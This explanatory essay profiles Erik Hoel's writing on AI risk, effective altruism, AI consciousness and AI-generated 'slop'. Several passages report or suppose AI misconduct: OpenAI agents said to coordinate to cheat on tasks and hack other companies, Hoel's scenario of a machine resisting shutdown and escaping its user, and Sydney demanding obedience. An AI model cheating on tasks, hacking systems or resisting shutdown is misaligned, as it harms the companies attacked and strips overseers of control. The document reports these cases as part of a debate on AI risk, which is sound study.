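# Erik Hoel as a humanist voice for AI caution

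## Erik Hoel, his newsletter and its readers

Erik Hoel is an American neuroscientist and novelist who writes The Intrinsic Perspective, a newsletter of essays on science, literature, education, consciousness and artificial intelligence. He has argued there for limits on AI since 2021, when he called for a ban on AI with general, human-like intelligence, and he later made part of that argument in The New York Times. Hoel's background is in consciousness research and fiction, and his reasons are mostly moral and cultural, whereas many of the best-known people who warn about AI come from computer science or from the overlapping rationalist and effective altruism movements.

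Hoel grew up around his mother's independent bookshop in Newburyport, Massachusetts, and worked there as a child. He has a doctorate in neuroscience from the University of Wisconsin-Madison. According to *Erik Hoel*, a biography by YHouse, an institute he helped to found, he worked at Wisconsin under Giulio Tononi on Integrated Information Theory, which ties consciousness to the way a system integrates information. His best-known idea, causal emergence, is a mathematical account of how a large-scale description of a system can capture stronger causal relationships than a description of its smallest parts. In his novel The Revelations (2021), eight young consciousness researchers gather in New York and one is murdered. The World Behind the World (2023) is a nonfiction book about consciousness, free will and the limits of science. He has also written essays for The Baffler and for The Atlantic,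 where in 2015 he asked whether television would ruin fiction.

Inside Higher Ed (2023) reported that Hoel started the newsletter in May 2021 on Substack, a platform that lets writers charge subscribers. He was then a research professor of biology at Tufts University, and he resigned in November 2022. He wrote in *Goodbye academia* that he left because his kind of interdisciplinary research attracts little grant money and everything he wrote for the public hurt his prospects. He charged $7 a month for the newsletter and put half of the content behind a paywall. Six months into full-time writing, it had replaced 80 percent of his Tufts salary. Hoel therefore sells human-written essays for a living, and the machine-written prose he complains about competes with them. That financial interest is relevant to his complaints, though it doesn't make him wrong.

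He has since gone back to science. Big Think interviewed him in August 2025 after he published a new paper on emergence, and in February 2026, in *My New Org to Solve Consciousness (or Die Trying)*, he introduced Bicameral Labs, a nonprofit institute for testing theories of consciousness. AI is a large part of the motive. In *We Consciousness Researchers Have Failed You* (2026), he imagines a student in love with a chatbot that says it loves him back, and argues that science cannot tell the student that the chatbot is lying. He adds that AI systems would deserve rights and protections if they turned out to be conscious.

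### What he publishes, and for how many

Hoel says the newsletter is about "consilience", the convergence of evidence from different fields on one truth. He promises that he writes every word himself, though he uses AI to search for material and to check drafts for errors. He bans anyone who posts AI-written comments.

Hoel's newsletter covers a wide mix of subjects. His *Sitemap* for 2025 lists 42 posts. Ten have AI, a chatbot or AGI (artificial general intelligence) in the title, and seven of those are link round-ups whose titles also mention subjects such as sperm whales, fake dire wolves or an asteroid. Counting by title slightly understates the coverage of AI, since "Welcome to the semantic apocalypse" is also about it. Five posts concern the education of children, with a good deal about teaching a three-year-old to read. Others discuss the original Oz books, John von Neumann and Hoel's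 theory of emergence.

By 2026 the newsletter had shifted toward AI. Of the twelve posts Hoel published between April and mid-November, at least ten deal with AI, though three of those cover it only as one item in a round-up. The only post that clearly doesn't discuss AI is about buying a house.

In *The art of the Substack* (April 2025), Hoel put the number of subscribers at 60,000 but did not say how many of them pay. In mid-2026 the newsletter directory Reletter listed *The Intrinsic Perspective* with "thousands of paid subscribers" and 250 issues. The twelve recent posts each drew between 80 and 459 likes and between 8 and 123 comments. The September call to ban "smart machines making smarter machines" drew 254 likes and 117 comments, and an October piece on what to tell children about AI drew 96 likes and 13 comments.

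Even 459 likes is less than one percent of 60,000 subscribers. But most people who read an email never like it, and a subscriber count includes people who no longer open the emails, so neither number gives the true readership. Like counts also keep changing for a while after publication. Hoel's April essay on consciousness research had 262 likes after three weeks and 302 by November. The counts can still be used to compare Hoel's posts roughly with one another. They don't show who the readers are, whether any of them work on AI or write law, or whether a like came from someone Hoel persuaded or someone who already agreed with him.

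In July 2026 Substack added Pangram, a program that estimates whether a person or a model wrote a text, so that people using the app could check any new post. Hoel wrote in *Goodbye Slopstack!* (2026) that this "basically saves the platform". Slopstack was his name for a Substack full of "slop", the low-quality text, images, music or video that people make in bulk with generative AI. He conceded that Pangram is not very reliable on a single paragraph, but expected it to mistake human writing for AI only in isolated cases. He was still publishing on Substack in November.

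### Two movements he does not belong to

The rationalist community grew up around the website LessWrong and the essays of Eliezer Yudkowsky, and its members were debating AI risk long before chatbots. They often reason in terms of expected value, which means they multiply the worth of each possible outcome by its probability, add up the results, and choose the action with the highest total. This method can give great weight to small reductions in existential risk, the risk that humanity goes extinct or permanently loses its future. Lowering the chance of extinction by one in a million saves an expected 8,000 of the eight billion people alive, not counting future generations. Some of the movement's leaders no longer argue from small probabilities. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares titled their 2025 book on superhuman AI *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, though many rationalists think the odds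 are better than that. In an anniversary post, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer* (2026), Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien recall that a congressman held up the book in Congress that January.

Effective altruism, or EA, is a movement that tries to do the most good per unit of money or effort. Its founding argument comes from the philosopher Peter Singer, who argues that a person who would muddy their clothes to pull a drowning child out of a shallow pond has just as much reason to save a distant child by giving money. Michael Nielsen, who writes about the movement from outside, describes smart, idealistic young people who change careers for it and commit a large share of their income to charities they consider effective. EA donors have supported global health and animal welfare, and are among the largest funders of AI safety research. Many people belong to both the EA and AI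 safety movements.

Hoel shares some of their conclusions. He has called Yudkowsky "presciently correct" for warning early about AI safety, and he thinks EA is right about animal suffering. He is an outsider because he rejects the moral arithmetic. He has also doubted the classic rationalist account of how AI goes wrong, in which a system forms hidden goals and pursues them against its makers. In February 2026 he wrote that when current models fail, they mostly "slop around". That judgment soon looked outdated. Yudkowsky and colleagues describe OpenAI agents that got onto the internet within months, coordinated to cheat on their tasks and, from July, hacked other companies.

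Hoel is not far outside the effective altruism (EA) and AI safety communities. An EA organisation once gave him money. In November 2026, he and Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on existential risk, published *The Rights Monster*, a working paper arguing that legal personhood for AI would be unjustified and disastrous. The same month, in *Introducing: Qualiaphobic AI*, Hoel proposed his own safety programme. Engineers would design systems that no present or future theory of consciousness could count as conscious, so people could know that the systems feel nothing without first having to solve consciousness.

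### "Swallow or dilute"

Hoel criticises EA in *Why I am not an effective altruist* (2022), which he wrote partly because the same EA organisation was offering $20,000 for the best criticism of the movement. He objects to utilitarianism, the view that the right act is the one that produces the greatest total well-being. He thinks EA inherited it from Singer, and he calls it a poison that effective altruists can either swallow whole or dilute.

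Hoel begins with a case where counting lives seems to give the right answer. Most people would switch a runaway trolley from a track with five people on it to a track with one. But hardly anyone approves of a surgeon who murders a healthy stranger and gives the organs to five dying patients, though this also trades one life for five. Hoel compares counting lives to Newtonian physics, which works for cannonballs but fails for galaxies. He makes the same objection to Singer's pond argument. If the money for the opera should go to a starving child, so should the money for the museum, the local homeless shelter and the nature reserve, and so on until every resource on Earth supports as many human lives as possible.

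The philosopher Derek Parfit called that end state the "repugnant conclusion". Suppose ten billion people have a well-being of 100 units each, for a total of one trillion. Two trillion people whose lives are barely worth living, at 1 unit each, have a total of two trillion, so a utilitarian who goes by totals has to prefer their world. Hoel claims that utilitarians reach conclusions like this wherever they extend their reasoning beyond small, tidy examples, and that this case, which philosophers often treat as a puzzle about population size, is only the clearest.

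Hoel says this happens because goods and evils do not all sit on one scale. He quotes the argument that enough hiccups must add up to something worse than one person being torn apart by sharks, and flatly denies it. He says evils form a partially ordered set, meaning that only some pairs can be ranked against each other.

Hoel uses "well-ordered" to mean what mathematicians call totally ordered, but the larger problem is that incomparability doesn't support his conclusion. If a girl's death and a vast number of hiccups couldn't be ranked, neither would be worse, and the ranking would give no reason to save the girl. He needs her death to be worse than any number of hiccups. That view is consistent, and it doesn't require gaps in the ranking, only that small evils never sum to a great one. But anyone who holds that no quantity of small benefits can outweigh a death has to explain why people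 may drive across town to buy a remedy for a trivial complaint, at a tiny risk of killing a pedestrian.

Hoel's example of swallowing the poison is Yudkowsky's slogan "shut up and multiply". Those who dilute it add rules, such as counting meaning as well as pleasure, forbidding harm, ruling out fanaticism, or maximising average rather than total happiness (the average would favour one happy person over a planet of unhappy ones). To Hoel these are epicycles, the extra circles Ptolemy used to make Earth-centred astronomy fit the sky. His strongest evidence is a 2021 paper on tiny chances of enormous payoffs, written by the head of the FTX Foundation, an EA funder. Its conclusion is that one must accept one of three options that all "seem deeply unpalatable": passing up vast gains to avoid a slight increase in risk, staking vast gains on remote odds, or giving up the principle that if A beats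 B and B beats C, then A beats C.

The half-joking advice at the end is the part that bears on AI. Hoel tells effective altruists to keep diluting by talking about the future of humanity and reducing existential risk, which few people oppose and many different moral views can justify. He says outright that people don't have to be effective altruists to agree with the movement about AI safety, and his own warnings depend on that being true.

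A reader responded the next day on the EA Forum, the movement's discussion site, with *Discussion on Erik Hoel's "Why I am not an effective altruist"*. The reader called Hoel's essay a very good post, tended to agree with its core, and asked how anyone would measure effectiveness except by maximising utility. Hoel's view allows an answer, because a donor can compare two malaria charities by deaths prevented per dollar without supposing that deaths and operas share a scale. But the donor can no longer compare causes, such as malaria and AI safety, and that comparison is much of what separates EA from careful giving in general. Other defenders reply that EA includes many non-utilitarians, so refuting utilitarianism leaves most of EA's practical advice standing. Hoel would call that dilution, which he has already said he prefers.

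### Being read and changing minds

Other outlets took up the essay. *Defective Altruism* (2022), an attack on the movement in Current Affairs, said that Hoel "completely devastates" EA's philosophical underpinnings. Russ Roberts interviewed him about the essay for the podcast EconTalk, in *Erik Hoel on Effective Altruism, Utilitarianism, and the Repugnant Conclusion* (2022). In November 2022 the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed. Its founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, had been one of EA's main donors, and Hoel, in *FTX*, called the company the movement's own creation. None of this establishes that he turned anyone against EA. Current Affairs praised him while making its own case against the movement, and FTX's collapse gave people a reason to doubt EA that was unrelated to the repugnant conclusion.

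Any claim about his influence on opinion about AI faces the same difficulty. An editor who commissions or reprints an essay, or a broadcaster who invites its author, has judged that an audience will want the argument. Follow-up reporting is stronger evidence, because a journalist has spent time checking the claim or developing it further. A published reply shows that someone thought the argument needed an answer, though they may have rejected all of it.

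Hoel also drew attention for writing on subjects other than AI. Eric Gilliam, in *Birds, Frogs, and … Squirrels?* (2022), answered Hoel's resignation letter and introduced him as the "guy who wrote" an essay on aristocratic tutoring. The newsletter was then a year and a half old, and to those readers Hoel was a writer on education. The journalist Derek Thompson lists The Intrinsic Perspective among the newsletters he recommends, next to others on construction and economics. He recommends the whole newsletter, which also covers subjects such as whales.

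Readers' own accounts are the closest thing to direct evidence that Hoel has changed minds. Under *Goodbye academia*, one commenter told him that his essays had helped inspire them to start a Substack, but that effect doesn't concern AI. Comparable evidence on AI would be a reader saying what they used to think about it, what they think now, and that Hoel made the difference. A handful of such accounts would not represent his 60,000 subscribers, because the people who write them choose to do so and are mostly admirers.

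## The warning that AI threatens humanity, 2021 to 2026

Hoel first called for a ban within about two months of starting the newsletter. The title of *We need a Butlerian Jihad against AI* (2021) comes from Frank Herbert's Dune novels, which take place long after humanity revolted against its computers, destroyed them all and outlawed new ones. The ban became scripture: "Thou shalt not make a machine in the likeness of a human mind." "Butlerian" refers to Samuel Butler, whose 1872 novel Erewhon describes a civilisation that halts dangerous technologies in advance. According to Popular Science's *‘Dune’ tried to warn us against AI*, Herbert's rebels mostly feared the ruling class that controlled the machines. Hoel was more interested in the commandment, which forbids an act outright without requiring anyone to estimate the odds first.

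Hoel thought estimating the odds of utopia or extinction was futile. He said there was "just as much an argument" that AI would bring great hospitals and endless leisure as that robots would hunt people to death. If utopia is worth +100 and extinction −100, the expected value of building AI is +2 when utopia has a 51 percent chance and −2 when it has a 49 percent chance. A tiny change in a guess that nobody can check therefore reverses the conclusion.

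A sympathetic reader suggested that humanity could get around this by pausing for a few centuries, losing little because any benefits of AI will still be available in a hundred or a thousand years. That is itself an expected-value argument. At even odds, building now is worth 0, while waiting until utopia is 90 percent likely is worth +80, minus whatever people lose in the meantime. So Hoel was too quick to dismiss the arithmetic, which can support delay even when nobody knows how AI will turn out. Unlike Hoel's rule, however, the pause would end once AI was safe.

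Hoel held that strong AI is "immoral in and of itself", and asked what people would do with it "besides effectively have robotic slaves". He also called it an abomination because it did not evolve, and objected to the "monsters", the failed minds that developers would produce while trying to build it. One commenter replied that these are machines, not humans, and called his view "crypto-christianity". The commenter had a point about slavery, since a machine that feels nothing, such as a dishwasher, isn't a slave. Hoel could reply that science has no theory of consciousness, so nobody can show that a strong AI feels nothing. But that would make slavery only a possibility, and his objection would again depend on weighing odds.

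### What readers objected to

Another commenter saw in this the kind of human exceptionalism that people have used to ban embryonic stem cell research and to excuse cruelty to animals. The commenter also doubted that making synthetic minds would cause more harm than evolution inflicted on trillions of our ancestors. That comparison is weak, because nobody chose evolution, and deaths from cancer don't entitle anyone to cause more deaths. The stem cell parallel is a stronger objection, since people have often been disgusted by harmless things. A third reader had a better basis for the ban, writing that humans aren't special in the grand scheme of things, but "I like people. I am one." Parents can put their own children first without claiming that those children are better than others, and people can decline to build their replacements on the same grounds.

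Even readers who liked the rule worried about enforcing it. One pointed out that people in Dune adopted it only after a terrible war, and expected real societies to wait for clear danger too. By then, this reader argued, work on self-driving cars and language models would have made the parts available to everyone, and one violator would be enough to defeat the rule. A reader who grew up during the Cold War noted that decades of alarm had not eliminated nuclear warheads, even though they are useful only as threats. AI has other uses, which makes it harder to give up.

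Hoel replied in 2023 with an argument about cost. George Orwell had written in 1945 that an atom bomb as cheap as an alarm clock might bring barbarism, while one as expensive as a battleship would stay with a few powers. Hoel thought advanced AI was like the battleship, because leading models cost millions to train, only a handful of companies had succeeded, and he put the number of top researchers at under 1,000. But a trained model, unlike a battleship, can be copied, so high training costs limit who can build the next model without limiting who can run a leaked one. Hoel himself described how Facebook lent a language model to academics and someone uploaded it to the forum 4chan.

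The ban also needs a definition. Hoel conceded in 2021 that GPT-3, the best-known language model of the day, was not yet strong AI, though it might be getting close. A commenter asked how he could know that when he couldn't say what consciousness was. In 2023 Hoel separated intelligence from consciousness. He argued that a saloon on a film set isn't a real saloon, because there is nothing behind the door, but a machine that acts intelligently is intelligent. Researchers can test that intelligence with exam questions, so a legislator could define the ban by ability, or by a proxy such as the amount of computation used in training. Such a definition would address the danger, but it wouldn't identify which machines are conscious and would therefore be slaves.

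### The same image elsewhere

A 2023 essay in the political magazine Compact also invoked the Butlerian Jihad and went into more detail. It proposed an indefinite ban that would be stricter the more general, generative, open-ended and human-like a system is. National codes would govern each industry, with exceptions for uses such as data analytics, laboratory research and defence, and the great powers would regulate military AI among themselves, roughly as they did nuclear weapons. Its main concern was mass unemployment. The essay cites Butler and Yudkowsky but never mentions Hoel. Neither does Harper's Magazine's *The Gods of Logic* (2024), which opens with the jihad and closes with Herbert's commandment.

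Either writer might have read Hoel, but anyone who had read Dune and worried about AI could have connected the two without him. Reason's *Ronald Bailey Wonders If Artificial Intelligence Will Destroy Humanity* had already paired the same commandment with Nick Bostrom's new book Superintelligence in 2014, though one of Hoel's readers called the jihad idea novel. In The Blaze's *Against the Butlerian Jihad!*, a writer who opposes the idea recalls that people have been asking him about a real-life jihad since his own book came out in 2021.

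### Sydney and the case for panic

In February 2023 Microsoft released a chatbot called Sydney for its search engine, Bing. Users soon posted screenshots in which it demanded obedience or described itself as a rogue AI. Hoel took the title of *I am Bing, and I am evil* (2023) from one of its lines. He admitted that some of the screenshots might be hoaxes and that Sydney lacked the coherence and intelligence to threaten the world, but he was alarmed that Microsoft had released it anyway.

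Hoel presented AI as the third threat to the whole species, after nuclear weapons and climate change. Nine human species existed 300,000 years ago, and only ours is left. Hoel imagined Neanderthals welcoming Homo sapiens to their campfire and looking forward to the advances in hunting. He concluded that "corporations don't get to decide if we have competitors as a species". The Neanderthal comparison is vivid, but the two species competed for the same food and land, and evolution had already given both a drive to survive, so Hoel still had to explain why a machine would compete with humans.

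Hoel advised, "Right now, you don't need a plan. You just need to panic." He argued that someone convinced of the dangers of climate change in 1970 had no workable plan either, but was still right to become an activist. He signed a petition to unplug Bing and suggested throwing soup at OpenAI's doors, but ruled out violence. He doubted that a technical fix would work, comparing it to wording a wish so perfectly that a genie can't twist it.

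Cold Takes' *What does Bing Chat tell us about AI risk?* offers a calmer reading. It guesses that Sydney was acting out a kind of story it had seen before, and that Microsoft had perhaps used less of the training that makes chatbots polite, which might be easy to fix. Hoel agreed that Sydney itself wasn't dangerous, mainly because it got distracted and couldn't hold on to a plan, but he expected better models to lose that weakness. This warning has held up better than his portrait of Sydney, since the OpenAI agents that coordinated to cheat and hacked other companies in 2026 could pursue a goal over many steps.

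### What EconTalk's listeners heard

Russ Roberts, the economist who hosts EconTalk, said the essay gave him a bad feeling in the pit of his stomach. He interviewed Hoel on 6 March 2023 and released the recording on 3 April as *Erik Hoel on the Threat to Humanity from AI* (2023). The Hoover Institution, where Roberts is a fellow, says the show has an audience of more than 125,000, about twice the number of subscribers Hoel claimed two years later.

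On EconTalk (2023), Roberts calls Hoel "the first person who has actually caused me to be alarmed" about AI. Roberts had interviewed Bostrom in 2014 and remained a sceptic. Such a first-hand account of a change of mind, naming the person who caused it, is rare in the evidence about Hoel. Roberts credits the campfire image above all. He says it made his hair stand up and opened him to the possibility that the more analytical arguments might carry weight.

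Roberts still wondered whether Sydney was just completing text and he was reading human malice into it. Hoel answered that one can infer little about what a system can do from its training goal, just as humans do many things besides spreading their genes, which is what evolution optimised them for. Hoel's professors had considered AI a dead field, so he had been a sceptic himself until neural networks beat the best human players at Go. Roberts also doubted that anyone could stop people from trying to understand and improve things. Hoel replied that societies regulate only what they get worked up about, so people in AI safety should admit how scared they are.

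Early in the conversation, Hoel complained that people like Bostrom offer scenarios so specific that listeners quibble over the details. About forty minutes later he offered one himself, in which someone tells a highly intelligent machine to move a box across a room. The machine can't finish if someone switches it off or gives it a different task, so it has reasons to protect itself and to get away from its user. The campfire story lacks this step, which explains how a machine with no instinct for survival could come into conflict with people.

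Yudkowsky was the guest five weeks later. According to the episode description in *EconTalk podcast*, he insisted that once AI is smarter than people, "everyone on earth will die". Hot Air's *Does artificial intelligence doom us all?* (2023) quotes him calling this the obvious result under anything like current circumstances and saying that survival would require preparation and new scientific insights. Hoel made no such forecast. He said the problem might arrive in five years or in fifty, and he compared it to climate change, where people who disagree about the temperature can still agree on some regulation. In Economist Writing Every Day's *EconTalk Extra on Erik Hoel* (2025), an economist recalls his comparison with wild deer, which people don't hate but will happily build a parking lot over.

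That modesty made Hoel's case easier to accept and harder to test, since no single year's events could refute it. It also left him open to objections like those of the economist Tyler Cowen, who came on the show that May. According to the episode description in *My Russ Roberts podcast on AI risk* (Cowen, 2023), Cowen argues that the worriers need a more convincing case and are too willing to reduce freedom and empower the state against an uncertain risk. Hoel had asked for "a hefty roll of red tape" and said that actual plans could come later, but someone who wants to know what harm the restrictions would do can reasonably ask for the plan first.

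### From slop back to a ban

Hoel told Roberts that language models would flood the internet with "content sludge", but that he wouldn't stop AI for that reason alone. Over the next two years he came to put such harms first. He made the complaint about AI-generated content in The New York Times in 2024, and his 2025 essay on AI images in the style of Studio Ghibli described the loss of meaning as a nearer fear than superintelligence. The Intrinsic Perspective's *A green screen for thought itself* predicts that AI will strip the passion from thinking and writing, as computer graphics did from films. One of his readers had already argued in November 2021 that AI would take over human abilities one by one wherever that was profitable, and would damage human community long before strong AI arrived.

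Hoel returned to the idea of a ban on 15 September 2026 in *Humanity's Flight 93 Moment*, an essay subtitled "It's time to ban smart machines making smarter machines". On 11 September 2001, the passengers of Flight 93 learned what had happened to the other hijacked planes and attacked their hijackers. The comparison suggests that waiting has become the most dangerous choice.

Hoel's target had also narrowed. In 2021 he wanted to outlaw strong AI itself, whereas the new subtitle singles out one way of making it, which researchers call recursive self-improvement. In the Bing essay he had compared that idea to the early fear that an atom bomb would set the atmosphere on fire, and argued that AI was dangerous even if the theory was wrong. By 2026 companies were doing some recursive self-improvement. In May Anthropic said that its model Claude had written 80 percent of the code the company merged,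 and four days after Hoel's essay Fortune's *As AI companies get closer to 'recursive self-improvement'* (2026) described models that teach themselves as ever closer to reality. These developments make it easy to understand why "It's time" bases its case for the ban on timing.

The subtitle names no enforcer, and the act it names is hard to define. METR, an independent evaluator, published an estimate in November that shows why. According to Salvaggio's *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026), METR found that Anthropic's benchmark scores had improved as much in one year as they previously would have in two. It attributed 80 percent of the acceleration to AI assistance, "with substantial uncertainty". By that estimate, Anthropic would have moved at about 1.2 times its old pace without AI, rather than twice. People were still running the laboratory, so a ban on fully automatic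 AI research would not affect this speed-up. A ban on any AI help, however, would cover most of the code that Anthropic's engineers merge.

METR's figure supports Hoel's sense that something had changed, but it doesn't show a runaway process. In 1965, the mathematician I. J. Good described an "intelligence explosion" in which machines design better machines, which design better ones still. If the first generation takes twelve months and each later one takes half as long as the last, the total time (12 + 6 + 3 + …) never passes 24 months, and progress explodes within two years. If AI help doubles the pace only once, a new generation arrives every six months from then on. An estimate of one year's pace is consistent with both cases. Outsiders can't investigate much further, because Anthropic redacted the evidence METR found most useful. The company was also about to sell shares to the public,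 which gave it a reason to make its progress look fast.

Others had debated the same question in September without discussing Hoel's essay. Mark Brakel, policy director of the Future of Life Institute, responded to a joint statement by heads of state by calling for immediate limits in *We must pressure AI companies* (2026). The AI researcher Nathan Lambert took the other side in *Where I stand on RSI* (2026). He accepts that thousands of AI agents now do fairly productive work inside the leading companies, but says the step from there to extinction "feels very religious". He also recalls that the main risks people warned of in 2023 and 2024 did not arrive on schedule, though this counts for less against Hoel, who had set no schedule.

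### Machines that feel nothing

In the Bing essay, Hoel welcomed doubts about whether Sydney was sentient, because he thought they would create outrage and perhaps oversight. He asked readers what chance of sentience they would tolerate, 5 percent or 1 percent. Within three weeks he told Roberts that he personally doubted any language model was conscious. By June 2026 he said flatly that they aren't, and that thinking otherwise is "culturally dangerous". He argues in *A Disproof of Large Language Model Consciousness* (2025) that a trained model stops learning once it is in use, so a much simpler system, such as an enormous table of inputs and outputs, could in principle give identical answers. In his view, no testable and non-trivial theory could count the table as conscious, and language models are too similar to it to be treated differently. The argument doesn't apply to human brains, because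 they keep learning, and it might not apply to a future AI that did the same.

Hoel also objects to what people would do if they believed AI was conscious. In September 2025 he argued against giving chatbots "exit rights", the ability to leave a conversation. He had earlier told Roberts that if only unconscious machines were left on Earth in 200 years, humanity would have extinguished "the light of consciousness". Someone who wrongly thought the machines were conscious might see them as humanity's successors and not mind the outcome. Qualiaphobic AI, his plan for machines that could not count as conscious, is meant to remove doubt about whether they are. It would also answer his 2021 complaint, since a machine that feels nothing is hardly a slave. But it wouldn't make AI safe, because by his own account these systems' intelligence makes them dangerous.

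In an interview that Qureshi and Wiblin summarise, the Oxford philosopher Andreas Mogensen argues that consciousness may be neither necessary nor sufficient for moral consideration. A being's freedom, and whether it gets what it wants, might matter even if it experiences nothing. If he is right, removing all experience from a machine that still had its own aims would not settle Hoel's question about robotic slaves.

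## The New York Times essay on AI-generated content

Hoel's complaint about AI-generated content doesn't depend on machine consciousness or a forecast of extinction. He set it out at length in early 2024, in The Intrinsic Perspective's *Here lies the internet, murdered by generative AI*. After he published The World Behind the World, "workbooks" for it appeared on Amazon at $9.99, full of nonsensical summaries. Hoel estimated that each cost a few cents to make. At five cents apiece, one sale pays for about 200 of them before Amazon takes its share, so the seller has no reason to check their quality. He found the same economics at Sports Illustrated, which published AI-generated articles under invented authors' names, and in YouTube videos for toddlers. In one how-to video, the presenters bragged about a children's channel that had earned $1.2 million.

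Wired investigated the children's videos on 12 March, according to Passionfruit's *Cocomelon Ripoffs Are Targeting Kids*. Reality Defender, a company that detects deepfakes, analysed videos from several channels for Wired and found that AI had probably generated the scripts, the voices or both. Animation Magazine's *Some New AI-Generated Animated Content for Kids Pose Danger for Viewers* reports that two of the channels had more than 970,000 and 11 million subscribers. These findings support Hoel's claim that AI was reaching very young children, but a studio can use an AI-written script and still employ animators. YouTube told Wired that it would soon require creators to disclose synthetic content that looks realistic, a rule that seems not to cover most cartoons.

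### From the newsletter to the Times

The New York Times published Hoel's opinion essay "A.I.-Generated Garbage Is Polluting Our Culture" on 29 March 2024, although he had once explained in The Intrinsic Perspective why he kept turning the paper down. The essay reworked his material from around February. Hoel kept the passages on workbooks and toddlers and the comparison with pollution. He added a new opening about scientists who use AI to review each other's papers, and a passage on AI models that learn from other models' output. He cut a long section blaming OpenAI for worrying about malicious "actors" and overlooking ordinary users.

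He also changed his mind about detection. In the post he wrote, "You can't detect AI outputs reliably anyway," and called for a Clean Internet Act without saying what it would require. In the Times he said that companies could make their output detectable by watermarking it, and that the Act should force them to. Watermarking builds a hidden statistical pattern into the text or images a model produces.

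The Salt Lake Tribune reprinted the Times essay on 31 March, and The Week, a news digest, summarised it. On 21 May Hoel discussed it on the Boston public radio programme On Point, and WBUR's *How AI is polluting our culture* gives the transcript. Other stations also carried the programme, including WKNO (*How AI is polluting our culture*, 2024).

The Times essay also brought readers to Hoel's newsletter, The Intrinsic Perspective. In the comments on his announcement there, one reader said they had first heard of him that day and had just subscribed. Another replied "Same here", and a third said the piece had gained Hoel at least one subscriber. A reader who had tried to use AI in behavioural health called it the first article on the subject that had scared them. We can tell from these comments that the essay brought in a few subscribers, but not how many in total.

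### Pollution and the commons

Hoel bases his explanation on the "tragedy of the commons," which the ecologist Garrett Hardin wrote about in 1968. A herder who adds a cow to a shared pasture keeps all the profit, while every herder shares the damage to the grass, so each keeps adding cows until the pasture fails. Pollution follows the same logic. Suppose a spam website earns its owner $1 and wastes a tenth of a cent's worth of time for each of a million people. The total harm is $1,000, but the owner bears almost none of it and so publishes the site.

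The commons analogy describes search results and comment threads well. It is a weaker fit for "human culture", which Hoel names as the commons, because a bad cartoon doesn't use up a good one. It takes up space in a feed and makes parents less willing to trust a title. Those feeds also have owners. YouTube can delete a channel, a power Hardin's herders didn't have over their neighbours' cows.

YouTube may have little incentive to do so. Fortune (2026) reported that more than 135 organisations had signed a letter accusing the company of profiting from the AI slop it shows to children. The company can act when it wants to, as it did when it closed seven channels in response to *AI ‘Slop’ Is Flooding Children’s Media. Parents Should Be Very Alarmed* (Sullivan, 2026). This supports regulation, but mainly of the platforms, whereas Hoel's Act would regulate AI companies.

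On Point's host, Meghna Chakrabarti, asked Hoel how his fears about AI differed from earlier fears about the printing press. He answered that nobody fully understands how AI works or knows how capable it will become. Neither point explains why machine-made spam is worse than bad pamphlets. His later point about scale was better: ChatGPT can write a thousand student essays for a few dollars, whereas somebody had to write each pamphlet. Scientific American gives a more hopeful history, in which cheap media produced rubbish but also new kinds of creators, and audiences learned to want something better. It still agrees that slop now costs almost nothing to make and leaves people doubting what they see.

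Hoel also told Chakrabarti that if AI learned to produce perfect content at the click of a button, there might be no human writers or artists left. This worry is separate from the one about pollution, which is harmful because it is dirty. A flawless machine-written novel would instead compete with human novelists.

### What the peer reviews showed

The strongest evidence in the Times essay comes from *Monitoring AI-Modified Content at Scale* (Liang, Izzo and colleagues, 2024). Hoel reported that reviewers at one AI conference used the word "meticulous" almost 3,400 percent more than a year earlier, or about 35 times as often (the paper's figure is 34.7). But a rare word can become 35 times as common and still be rare, so the increase doesn't show how much of the text came from AI.

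To estimate that, Liang and colleagues took reviews written before ChatGPT and had a language model write reviews from the same instructions. They measured how often each adjective appeared in the two sets, then calculated which mixture of human and AI text best matched the newer reviews. For example, if an adjective appears in 1 of every 1,000 human sentences, 50 of every 1,000 AI sentences and 6 of every 1,000 new sentences, AI wrote about a tenth of the new sentences, since (6 − 1) ÷ (50 − 1) is roughly 0.10. The real calculation used all non-technical adjectives together. On test mixtures of conference reviews with known proportions, it was off by less than 2.4 percentage points.

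"Monitoring AI-Modified Content at Scale" estimated that AI had substantially modified between 6.5 and 16.9 percent of the review text at four conferences. At ICLR, where reviewers had begun using the word "meticulous" far more often, the estimate rose from 1.6 percent before ChatGPT to 10.6 percent after it. As Hoel said, reviews submitted in the last three days before the deadline contained more AI text. He left out the study's finding of no significant increase at 15 journals in the Nature group, which makes it harder to treat AI conferences as typical of science.

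Hoel wrote that significant numbers of researchers "were caught" handing their reviews to AI, or at least writing them with a lot of help. The evidence supports only the weaker claim. Liang and colleagues say they don't believe many reviewers had ChatGPT write entire reviews, and they show that reviewers who used it to expand their own notes would leave the same pattern. Their method also didn't catch individual reviewers, because it only estimates what share of all the reviews came from AI. Hoel cited it as proof that outsiders can detect AI text with "surprisingly high accuracy", but it can't show which reviews contain that text.

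By 2026 his stronger claim was closer to the truth. Pangram, the company behind the detector that Substack adopted, rated 21 percent of that year's ICLR reviews, or 15,899 of them, as fully AI-generated. ICLR had required reviewers to disclose any use of a language model. At ICML, another large AI conference, *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (Kim, Deng and colleagues, 2026) compared a ban on language models with a rule that allowed limited help. Of the surveyed reviewers under the ban, 22.5 percent admitted breaking it. Pangram rated only 52.2 percent of the reviews written under the ban as human, so either many reviewers broke the ban without admitting it or the software mistook some human writing for AI.

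The experiment also showed little harm. The conference accepted 27.0 percent of papers under one rule and 26.5 percent under the other, and reviews under the looser rule were slightly longer and rated slightly better. So many reviewers broke the ban that the comparison probably understates any effect of AI. Acceptance rates also wouldn't reveal a loss of variety among reviews, and Liang and colleagues had found more AI text in the reviews that most resembled others of the same paper.

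### "Cognitive micronutrients"

Hoel's claim about toddlers is more speculative. He asks whether human culture contains "cognitive micronutrients", such as coherent sentences and characters who don't vanish between scenes, that developing brains need. The blog Cultural Snow quoted the phrase, and one of his subscribers called it something an AI could never invent. But Hoel cites no study of children. In the Times he put the idea as a question, but he introduced it with "As a neuroscientist, this worries me", which gave a guess more authority than it deserves. He was more careful on the radio, where he described neuroscience as "a bunch of competing narratives and hypotheses", of which this was one.

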